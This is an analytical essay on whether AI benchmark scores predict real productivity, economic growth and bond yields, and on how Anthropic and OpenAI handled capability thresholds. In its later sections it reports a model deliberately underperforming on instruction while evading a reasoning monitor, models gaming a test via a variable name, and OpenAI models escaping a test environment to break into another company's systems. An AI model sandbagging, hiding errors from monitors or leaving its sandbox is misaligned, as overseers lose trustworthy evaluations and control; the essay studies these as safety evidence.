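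Earlier field studies found that AI raised programmers' output by 14% to 51%, but they measured output by things like lines of code, and AI can produce more lines without getting more work done. In this trial, the developers fixed the list of tasks before random assignment, so writing more code couldn't count as doing more work.

The setting was hard for AI, though. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards, the developers knew them intimately, and only 44% had used Cursor before. The slowdown is weak evidence about beginners or later models. The finding that skilled developers couldn't tell whether AI was speeding them up is more likely to last.

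METR (2026), whose researchers ran the trial, began a second one in August 2025 with newer tools and more than 800 tasks.

| Trial | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 of the same developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The change of sign looks like progress, and METR thinks it likely that AI was helping by early 2026. But it calls the new data very weak evidence of the size of the effect, because too many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks. One developer avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it.

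Productivity studies can greatly underestimate the time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. In an extreme example, a developer has eight 2-hour tasks on which AI saves 5% of the time, and two 20-hour tasks that AI cuts to 2 hours each. AI reduces her total from 56 hours to 19.2, a saving of about two-thirds, but if she keeps the two long tasks out of the study, the researchers measure only 5%. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis of the data, found speedups from 5% to 25% depending on the context, compared with an overall estimate of 6%.

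Surveying people directly avoids the selection problem, but people can still misjudge their own productivity. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported that AI made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. METR's own staff, who presumably knew the results of the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

### Would anyone accept the code?

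SWE-bench Verified counts a bug as fixed if the new code passes automatic tests. In a real project, a maintainer responsible for the code also has to agree to merge it. In a study published in March (METR, 2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 pieces of code by AI models without knowing whether a person or a machine had written them.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human fixes that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR rescaled the results so that 68% counted as 100%, which means a model with 34% of its code accepted would score 50%. Even with this upward adjustment, about half of the AI code that passed the tests would not have been merged. On average, the models scored 24 points lower when maintainers judged their code than on the automatic tests, so a model that scores 60% on the benchmark might get about 36% from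 maintainers.

Some of the rejected code failed to fix the bug or broke something else, but some was merely untidy or ignored the project's conventions. The models had one attempt, whereas a human programmer would read the reviewer's comments and try again. The newest model dates from September 2025. METR concludes that a benchmark score exaggerates how useful the models are without further help, not that they were incapable of satisfying the maintainers.

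OpenAI points out that the tests can also reject working fixes, because programmers often write them to check one particular fix. METR looked for such cases among failed attempts at 27 issues and found one, far fewer than OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified would suggest. The results may differ because OpenAI had picked out tasks that models often failed, and because a maintainer can turn down a fix that works.

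The maintainers' acceptance rate rose over time along with the benchmark score. It may have risen about 10 points a year more slowly, but that difference shrinks and loses statistical significance if only the best model of each period is counted. For code, higher scores did go with more acceptable work, but the score can't be read as the percentage of work that maintainers would accept.

### Why a better model may change little in a firm

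A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it every day.

Profits have responded less. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before, although models had improved greatly. This is probably the best single figure for arguing that benchmark scores measure nothing useful, but it has limits. McKinsey evidently surveys a different mix of companies from the Census Bureau, since 37% is more than the quarter of American businesses that use AI at all. The question also doesn't measure the size of the effect. And if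 every firm in an industry saves money with AI, competition may force them to pass the savings to customers, leaving profits unchanged.

A much better model may hardly change a firm's costs. Suppose an insurance claim takes ten hours of staff time, four for calculations and drafting and six for phoning the customer, chasing documents and getting approval. AI cuts the calculations and drafting to 24 minutes, but somebody needs an hour to check the work, so the total falls from 10 hours to 7.4. If the next model is perfect and instantaneous but the insurer still checks its work, the total falls by only another 24 minutes, to 7 hours, even though the model's benchmark score might have risen from 60% to 100%.

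Getting even the first saving takes effort. The insurer must securely connect the model to its records, which may be in a 20-year-old system. It is liable for wrongly refused claims, so it may still have a person sign off on each claim even if the model makes fewer mistakes than the staff. The 2.6 hours freed per claim save no money until a manager hires fewer people, takes on more customers or redesigns the process.

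Electric motors had a similar history. Factory owners gained little when they replaced the steam engine with one big motor. The large gains came decades later, after owners had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the work.

AI companies face fewer of these obstacles because their staff know the tools and write software professionally. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers get done, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with him, and the maintainers' verdicts give reason to doubt his assumption about quality. To avoid relying on the amount of code, Epoch AI estimated how long an experienced engineer would need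 to reproduce each change to OpenAI's Codex software by hand. On a small but growing share of working days, one contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work. AI models made those estimates, so they need checking too, but padding probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

Most firms still use AI for little of their work. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, a review of 18 months of forecasts, Todd (2026) puts the share of work tasks done with AI's help at 5.7% at the end of 2025. If AI cut the time for those tasks by a third, total working time would fall by 1.9%. That gain, accumulated over the three years since ChatGPT came out, would be less than a normal year's productivity growth.

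### Nadella's 10%

Nadella said AGI will have arrived when the developed world grows at 10% a year. The time an economy takes to double at a growth rate *g* is

$$T=\frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1+g)}$$

| Growth per year | Time to double | Size after 10 years (now = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 |
| 4.3% | 16 years | 1.5 |
| 10% | 7 years | 2.6 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 |

At 2%, a child born today would be 35 before the economy had doubled. At 10%, she would be in primary school.

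The US economy grew at an annualized rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate, which Axios reported in November. That rate is well above 2%, but it doesn't meet Nadella's criterion, which also covers the rest of the developed world. One quarter is also a poor guide to growth over a year.

AI can't be credited with the whole 4.3%, or even the part above 2%. Axios attributed the upward revision to consumer spending as well as to business investment driven by the AI build-out. The American government was also running a deficit of about 6% of GDP, which supports demand. A data centre adds to GDP when its owner pays the builders, whether or not anyone uses it. Investment on this scale shows that companies expect AI to be useful, but not that it has made the rest of the economy more productive.

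Output per hour worked is a better measure. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that it grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter, a rate at the low end of the range for the previous two years. That figure doesn't show an AI productivity boom, although the insurance example suggests it is too early for one to appear.

The required sums are also very large. A deficit of $1.9 trillion, equal to 6% of GDP, implies an economy of about $32 trillion. To grow by 10% instead of 2%, the United States would have to produce an extra $2.5 trillion in the first year. According to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of $100 billion by July. That is one twenty-fifth of the extra output, and some of the revenue came from abroad. Customers presumably get more value from AI than they pay for, but they would have to get far more to make up the difference.

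### What interest rates might reveal

Growth figures describe the past, but the economist Halperin thinks bond prices can show whether investors expect AI to transform the economy. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) sets out the argument.

Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has little reason to save now and may prefer to borrow. If nearly everyone expects that, there are many borrowers and few lenders, and interest rates have to rise until enough people are willing to lend. Fear of extinction has the same effect, because nobody saves for a future they don't expect to see. A simple version of the standard formula is

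$$r\approx\rho+\delta+\gamma g$$

where *r* is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), *ρ* is people's impatience, *δ* is the yearly chance of a catastrophe that makes savings worthless, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, and *γ* is how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer.

Roytburg reported Halperin's rule of thumb that one more percentage point of growth adds about one point to real interest rates, which means that *γ* is about 1. If *ρ* is 1% and we ignore catastrophes, the real rate is 3% with 2% growth and 11% with 10% growth.

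An expected boom should raise long-term interest rates years before it begins. If investors expected five years of 2% growth and then five years of 10%, the average would be 6%, and a ten-year bond should already pay about 7% above inflation. Halperin prefers bonds to shares for measuring expected growth because share prices also depend on competition, risk and the fortunes of particular companies. AGI could even push share prices down, since higher interest rates make future profits worth less today.

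Chow and colleagues found that higher real interest rates tended to precede faster growth in the US, Britain, Australia and Canada, and they got similar results with survey data on inflation expectations from 89 countries. This supports the general link but can't show that it holds at growth rates of 10% or 30%, which no large rich country has sustained.

In the forum post that came before the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that real interest rates at 30- to 50-year horizons were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or markets were badly underestimating it.

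The ten-year real yield has risen since, reaching 2.92% on November 16, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). Roytburg reported that real rates have climbed by three to four percentage points since 2021. They are still far below the 7% in the example, so investors as a group are evidently not counting on an early boom, though they could still think one possible. A 10% chance of the boom in the example would raise expected growth by 0.4 percentage points a year and the ten-year rate by about the same amount, which would be hard to detect in a rise that has several other causes.

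### The quarrel over the rise in yields

Analysts disagree about how much of the increase comes from AI, and by what route.

*Why the surge in bond yields could be a positive* (Phillips, 2026) takes an optimistic view of the rise in yields. The five-year Treasury yield rose by 0.72 percentage points in the month to late September, and the real yield accounted for 0.66 points of that rise. Some analysts read this as a sign that investors expected stronger growth. *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (The News International, 2026) reports that strategists at the bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly through growth expectations. They ranked inflation and government deficits as larger causes.

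But AI can raise interest rates even if nobody expects it to raise growth. Technology companies have to borrow to build data centres, and lenders want a higher return when so many bonds are for sale. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, reported that companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. Economists at AMRO, a research body for East Asian economies, studied 14 bond issues by five such companies and found that the ten-year Treasury yield rose by 0.038 percentage points more on announcement days than on other days (Newsroom America, *AI Bond Boom Lifts US Treasury Yields, AMRO Analysis Finds*, 2026). Even if all 14 rises had lasted, they would total only about half a percentage point.

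Two falls in AI shares offered something like a natural experiment, but the evidence from them is mixed. *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* (Yardeni, 2026) reports that an AI scare on October 15 lowered the ten-year yield by 0.09 percentage points despite two bad inflation reports. *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Brooks, 2026) examines a week in early November when investors worried about tighter rules for data centres. Two-year and ten-year yields fell that week, but the rate that markets implied for the decade starting ten years later did not. Brooks blames government debt for the high long-term rates. Single days and weeks are weak evidence for either view, and both could be right if AI matters more for rates over the next ten years and deficits matter more over the ten after that.

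### Could AGI lower interest rates?

A deeper objection is that good news about AI might push interest rates down. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined US bond yields around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

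Halperin's argument implies the opposite. In a model like his, with *γ* equal to 2, the average fall means that a release lowered expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or cut the yearly chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction by about 0.1 points. It would be strange if a better AI model made investors gloomier about growth, so Andrews and Farboodi consider other explanations. For instance, AI's gains may go to rich households that save most of their income, or a richer government may become a safer borrower.

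Caleb Maresca of New York University modelled a version of this in which people own different assets. If AI replaces most labour, the owners of risky assets get much richer while the people who buy safe bonds may not, so the economy can boom without much effect on the interest rate on safe bonds. In his baseline model, growth rises from 2% to 11% and the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero, according to Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). Andrews and Farboodi cite a related finding that yields fell around releases of closed AI models but rose around releases of models that anyone can download. That would be consistent with interest rates depending on who gets the gains, but it doesn't establish that they do.

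Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". People have less reason to save if growth in the 2030s means more of the same goods, but if it means a treatment that adds 20 healthy years, they may save hard to afford it, which would lower interest rates.

A real yield of 2.92% is therefore some evidence against an imminent boom, but much weaker evidence than Halperin's rule of thumb implies. Economists would have to agree on the sign of the effect before anyone could use bond yields to check benchmark scores.

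### What the trends did predict

Todd compared what happened with forecasts by AI experts, the public, company leaders and superforecasters (people with the best records in forecasting world events). Most of the forecasts were too low.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
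| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| GDP and employment | Most forecasters: no large effect yet | No large effect yet |

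Todd was more bullish than most, but his forecasts for the first two were still far off, partly because he hadn't fully taken in that when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big as a rise from 10% to 20%. A score that starts at 2% and doubles every year reaches 32% in four years, whereas adding two points a year would give a forecast of 10%.

Forecasters do better over short periods. Epoch AI checked a survey of predictions for 2025 and found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, very close to the actual 40.7%. The median was far off only for the hacking benchmark Cybench, where it was 20 points too low. But an older Open Philanthropy study of Metaculus forecasts also found that people had underestimated progress on benchmarks.

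This shows that people can roughly forecast benchmark scores. Whether the scores predict anything else is a separate question, and mathematics is the most impressive case. FrontierMath problems have known answers, and Todd had suspected a large gap between solving those and having new ideas. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI wouldn't solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of doing so by the end of 2027.

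By September 2026, models had reached 94% on FrontierMath. That month AI seems to have solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, although Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. In November, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. These results would have badly surprised anyone who had dismissed the rising mathematics scores as test-taking, and the speed of progress surprised most people who had taken the scores seriously.

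Mathematics is also about the easiest field in which to turn ability into results. Proving a theorem doesn't require phoning customers or connecting to an old records system, and a computer can check the proof. The mathematics scores predicted real achievements in a field with hardly any of the obstacles that the insurer faces, which doesn't guarantee that benchmark scores will predict achievements in nursing or sales.

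Revenue is a broader test because customers pay with their own money. *AI 2027*, a scenario many readers thought wildly aggressive, put the largest AI company's annual revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, and Anthropic's was about $65 billion. But Todd's revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of the year may be too high. Higher scores also may not explain the rise in revenue, since companies spent more on sales and more people heard of the products.

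### Empty scores or slow adoption?

Benchmark scores have risen sharply while productivity has grown at an ordinary pace. People who share Nadella's suspicion of benchmark hacking see this as proof that the scores are meaningless, while others think the economic effects are delayed. Narayanan and Kapoor hold the second view, although people often take them for sceptics about AI's abilities. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they caution that readers who came round to their view because GPT-5 disappointed them may have misunderstood it. Halperin discussed bottlenecks to AI-driven growth in the Future of Life Institute's *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)* (2025).

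The current growth figures can't decide between the two, because both explanations predict them. Other observations could.

| What to observe | If the scores are empty | If adoption is slow |
|---|---|---|
| Workers with a higher-scoring model, in the same job | Get no more done | Get more done |
| New firms that organise themselves around AI | Do no better than old ones | Pull ahead of old ones |
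| Firms that adopted AI several years ago | Gains stay flat | Gains grow each year |
| Industries that use AI most, such as software | Productivity grows as it does elsewhere | Productivity speeds up there first |

The comparison in the first row would be the cheapest to run, and it would avoid the problem that spoiled METR's second trial, which was that developers refuse to work without AI. Many would probably agree to be randomly assigned either this year's model or last year's. If the newer model scores 20 points higher on a coding benchmark but its users finish no sooner and maintainers like their work no better, the higher score didn't predict more useful work. If its users finish much sooner, the score did predict useful work, and researchers should look for the missing growth in the rest of the firm.

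The evidence so far favours delay over exaggerated scores as the explanation for the gap between benchmark results and useful work. That evidence comes mainly from mathematics and from software, where maintainers' acceptance of AI-written code rose along with test scores. But the maintainers in METR's study also rejected half of the code that had passed the tests, so exaggerated scores explain part of the gap.

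Delay can be used to excuse any disappointing figure indefinitely, but supporters of this explanation could make it testable by setting a date. Suppose that by the end of 2030 AI helps with a third of all work, up from 5.7% five years earlier, and saves a third of the time on that work. Output per hour would then have to grow about two percentage points a year faster than it otherwise would, roughly double its pace in 2026. If AI is that widespread by then and productivity is still growing at 2%, the time savings will have been illusory, like the 20% that developers in METR's study thought they had saved.

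## What companies did when models reached capability thresholds

Economic data may not show until 2030 whether benchmark scores meant much, but there is already a record of how companies have used capability thresholds. Since May 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have several times added safeguards to a model, or held it back, because it might be able to do something dangerous. If safety planning needs thresholds, at least some of these decisions would have been different without them.

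| Decision | Threshold | Main evidence | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Serious help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Anthropic had not worked out whether the model crossed it | Switched on the stronger ASL-3 safeguards |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Meaningful help for a novice who wants to create a known biological or chemical threat | Nothing definitive | Rated the product "High" and switched on the matching safeguards |
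| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Apparently none | Serious flaws that the model had found in widely used software | Gave access only to selected partners |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, August–September 2026 | Attacks on many well-defended systems without human help | Benchmarks and expert trials | Paused some internal work, then released the model in stages |

### Acting without proof

Anthropic's policy in May 2025 required the company to use stronger safeguards unless it had determined that a model was far enough below the capability threshold. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with those safeguards while saying that it didn't know whether the model needed them. It had thought the same might happen with its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Sonnet turned out not to need the safeguards, but the company began preparing anyway, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level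 3 Protections* (2025).

Some of the safeguards were filters that blocked detailed help with weapons. Others protected the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, from theft. Anthropic limited how fast data could leave its secure systems so that copying a large model would take a long time. If the limit were one megabyte per second, copying one terabyte of weights would take more than 11 days, and someone would probably notice.

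None of this was likely to bring in customers. The filters use extra computing power and, as Anthropic admitted, sometimes block harmless questions. A worried company might have done some of this without a policy, but launching first and waiting for clear evidence of danger would have been easier. The threshold probably made a difference, mainly because Anthropic had decided in advance what to do if it wasn't sure.

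OpenAI made a similar choice two months later with ChatGPT agent, a tool that can gather data and book travel for its user. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the company's first product rated High for biology. OpenAI acknowledged that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause biological harm. The model's scores on dangerous-capability tests were similar to those of the earlier o3, which OpenAI had placed below the High threshold, according to BGR, so the scores alone can't explain the new rating.

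*Risky Business*, published by NTI, a group that works to prevent nuclear and biological disasters, praised OpenAI's caution as an example for other developers. Without a threshold, OpenAI would have had little reason to add biology safeguards to a product used for tasks such as booking travel, though it may also have been following Anthropic. The drawback is that a High rating given without proof reflects the company's caution rather than the model's demonstrated abilities.

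Switching on safeguards doesn't guarantee that they work. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its filters that it had overlooked for eleven months. It raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, but only to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

### What a perfect score can't show

Developers use dangerous-capability tests mostly to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A model that fails questions any competent virologist could answer probably can't stand in for a virologist. But passing doesn't show that a model has the dangerous ability, because answering questions is much easier than making a weapon.

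Suppose a model that has the dangerous ability always passes the test. If *p* is the developer's initial estimate of the chance that a new model has the ability, and *q* is the chance that a harmless model passes too, the estimate after a pass should be

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)q}$$

Consider a developer who initially estimates a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and a test that every dangerous model and a fifth of harmless models pass. A pass raises the estimate to 36%, and a failure lowers it to zero. But if every harmless model also passes, the estimate stays at 10%.

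Some of OpenAI's biology tests are close to this point. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists four tests for the High threshold, with pass marks based on how well human experts did.

| Test | Pass mark | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
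| Errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra refuses many of these questions, so OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers to get an upper limit. On the 60-question multiple-choice test, Astra answered 38 correctly and refused or sidestepped 16, which makes 54 out of 60, or 90%. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio leaves refusals out of its own scores, which would give Astra 38 out of 44, or 86%. Astra passes by either method, but both results depend on an assumption about the questions it declined to answer.

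OpenAI suspects that both the multiple-choice test and the one on unpublished procedures are at or near saturation, and is considering dropping them. More than a year after ChatGPT agent, it still describes Astra's High rating as a precaution and says that studies of people working in real laboratories could change its mind.

Scores mattered more in OpenAI's decision about its Critical threshold for biology, which covers help for an expert who wants to create a dangerous new threat. Astra fell short on all four of the current tests, and OpenAI concluded that the model didn't need the Critical safeguards. But the pass marks depend partly on judgment. OpenAI wrote that setting a pass mark "is difficult" for three of the four tests, and it chose those marks after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts.

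A low score can mislead too. In a test that OpenAI has now retired, the model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. Only one in each set did, so a random pick would have been right 20% of the time. Astra scored 0.0% and its predecessor 7.6%. Scores that far below chance probably reflect how the models answered more than what they knew about biology. OpenAI also found that some interim versions had worked out from a variable name in the test's software that there was only one right answer.

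A more serious worry is that a model might fail on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy dropped from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that if a model tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Astra was following instructions, so this isn't evidence that it has ever deliberately done badly on a test without being told to. But the result weakens any argument that a model is safe because it scored badly on such a test.

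Anthropic uses expert trials more for its second biology threshold, CB-2, which covers new weapons. In June 2026, it decided that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In November, it published a trial in which expert teams had 16 hours to complete a research task with Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5, but no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

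Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 was still below the CB-2 threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but asked what higher number would have changed the decision. Mowshowitz calls such borderline decisions "a function of vibes", but accepts that most of them are good. The complaint is fair, because a team saving 15 days on an unworkable plan could be evidence that the model is above the threshold or below it.

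Saturation can also give a company a reason to discount a worrying result. In September, a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual refusals scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic qualified the result because the test appeared to be saturated and relied on simulations. That caveat may be correct, but OpenAI treated possible saturation in its biology tests as compatible with a High rating.

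### Finding flaws in real software

A hacking test can resemble the real danger much more closely than a biology test can, because a tester can safely let a model attack a copy of a real program. Anthropic said in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave the model only to selected partners to give the software industry time to prepare, as Willison (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

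Benchmark scores would have been weaker evidence. The model saturated nearly all existing hacking benchmarks, according to *Section 3*, an outside summary of part of its system card, so its scores no longer measured the full extent of its hacking ability.

No threshold seems to have required Anthropic to restrict Mythos. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz points out that the company still left hacking out of its core threat models in August, and attributes this to the argument that hacking alone isn't catastrophic enough. Mythos is therefore the best evidence that a developer can hold back a dangerous model without a threshold requiring it to.

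But outsiders had no rule for predicting the restriction or when it would end. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with stricter safeguards. The company had its own reason to think the restriction could help for only a limited time, since it expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and thought some might release them without adequate safeguards.

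OpenAI did have a threshold for hacking, and its handling of Astra is the fullest example of one in use. On August 6, the company decided it could not rule out that Astra had Critical abilities. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the decision the next day, and also announced a pause on any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. By September 1, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company believed the model had reached the threshold.

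Two days later, OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying customers within days, Axios reported. OpenAI limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. The release came four weeks after the first warning.

OpenAI needed more than Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a test based on known software flaws, to reach its conclusion. In one task, the model couldn't exploit the flaw it was given but succeeded by recalling a different past flaw. OpenAI suspected that such recall had inflated the score, so it built another version of the test from 20 flaws made public after the model's training data ended. Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it used two flaws that nobody had reported before.

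The most convincing evidence came from trials in which experts supervised Astra for safety but could not give it ideas. It broke into a browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that that copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they had Astra try the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. In a separate trial, it took control of a well-defended operating system within 12 hours.

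Results from outside testing were more mixed. The security company Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. One of the two ways to meet OpenAI's threshold is to break into "many" hardened systems, but the expert trials OpenAI described covered one browser and one operating system. OpenAI could have used these limited results to argue for a lower rating but chose the higher one, which counts against the suspicion that companies always interpret vague thresholds in their own favour.

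The threshold's effect is harder to judge because in July OpenAI models had left a test environment and broken into another company's systems. In response, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, and it did not restart one large run until August 28. It would surely have tightened security even without a threshold. The framework is probably why OpenAI extended strict controls to Astra, which had not been involved in the incident, before any customer could use it.

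### The speed of AI research

Tests of whether AI can automate AI research are running into the same problem. OpenAI replaced an older set because one test was becoming saturated and another contained problems that no model could solve under the test conditions. One of the replacements uses 41 bugs from the company's own experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra solved 32 of them (78%), which was below OpenAI's mark for its High threshold. But only nine bugs remain unsolved, so OpenAI can't use this test to rule out the ability in many more models.

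Anthropic's best task-based tests have already saturated, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. The company's threshold depends on whether AI progress has doubled in speed, so it can instead estimate the speed directly, which avoids saturation but is very uncertain. METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up had a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*), so the true figure could be above or below two.

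Anthropic's public report in August put the speed-up below a factor of two and sounded more certain than its private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR read, added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". But Anthropic thought its central estimate, just under two, was more likely to be too high than too low.

METR thought Anthropic's July models might have crossed the threshold, but it agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. The omission still kept readers from learning how close the decision was, which they would need to know to judge it.

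If Anthropic had published the evidence it redacted from METR's later assessment, other researchers could have evaluated it for themselves. The evidence still might not have settled the matter, since METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic did not consider the threshold crossed when it published the Mythos 5.2 system card in November. Mowshowitz objected strongly, citing METR's findings. Anthropic later announced that it had met the threshold, based on forecasts rather than on a test that a current model had passed.

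### Rules that changed as models got closer

In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its next level of safeguards, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. It had not publicly defined ASL-4 when it activated ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4, although it said it had ruled out the need for more advanced safeguards. Outsiders couldn't check that claim against an unpublished standard. Anthropic said its October 2024 policy had already replaced the 2023 promise.

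Anthropic's two revisions of the AI research threshold, in April and July 2026, also deserve some suspicion. Both removed easier ways to reach it, and the July revision came only weeks before the report in which Anthropic put itself below two. The aim of catching runaway progress makes sense, but the explanation would be more persuasive if the company had settled the definition while still far from the threshold.

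Companies sometimes change a test for reasons other than avoiding a result. OpenAI retired two of its Critical biology tests in Astra's system card, but it had been working on replacements before it began testing the model, and Astra fell short of the old pass marks as well. Safety researchers have to replace saturated tests because they can learn nothing more from them. The useful safeguard is to publish the last results from the old test alongside the first from the new one, as OpenAI did.

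Outside testers could in principle catch a company that changes its rules or tests to suit itself, but they depend on the company for access. The UK's AI Security Institute had limited time with Astra and could not complete its tests of whether people can monitor the model's reasoning when it works as an agent. It did find that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring.

### Who has to prove what

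In these four decisions, the companies relied mostly on expert trials, flaws in real software, or a rule about what to do when they weren't sure. Benchmark scores contributed to the first alarm about Astra and still helped OpenAI rule out an ability when the model failed, but they did not settle any of the decisions alone.

A rule for what to do when the evidence is inconclusive matters more as tests saturate. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking, so it acted as though the model had. In the same month, Anthropic privately thought it plausible that its research had more than doubled in speed, but it did not treat its threshold as crossed because it required evidence that it had been.

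If a developer has to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and every new model passes every test for such abilities, every new model needs the strongest safeguards, even if it may be harmless. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 worked this way until the company loosened its commitments in February 2026. If someone instead has to show that the model is dangerous, the developer can proceed as long as the evidence is ambiguous, and a saturated test will never prove that it is dangerous. When a framework doesn't specify which rule applies, the people who want to launch the model choose.
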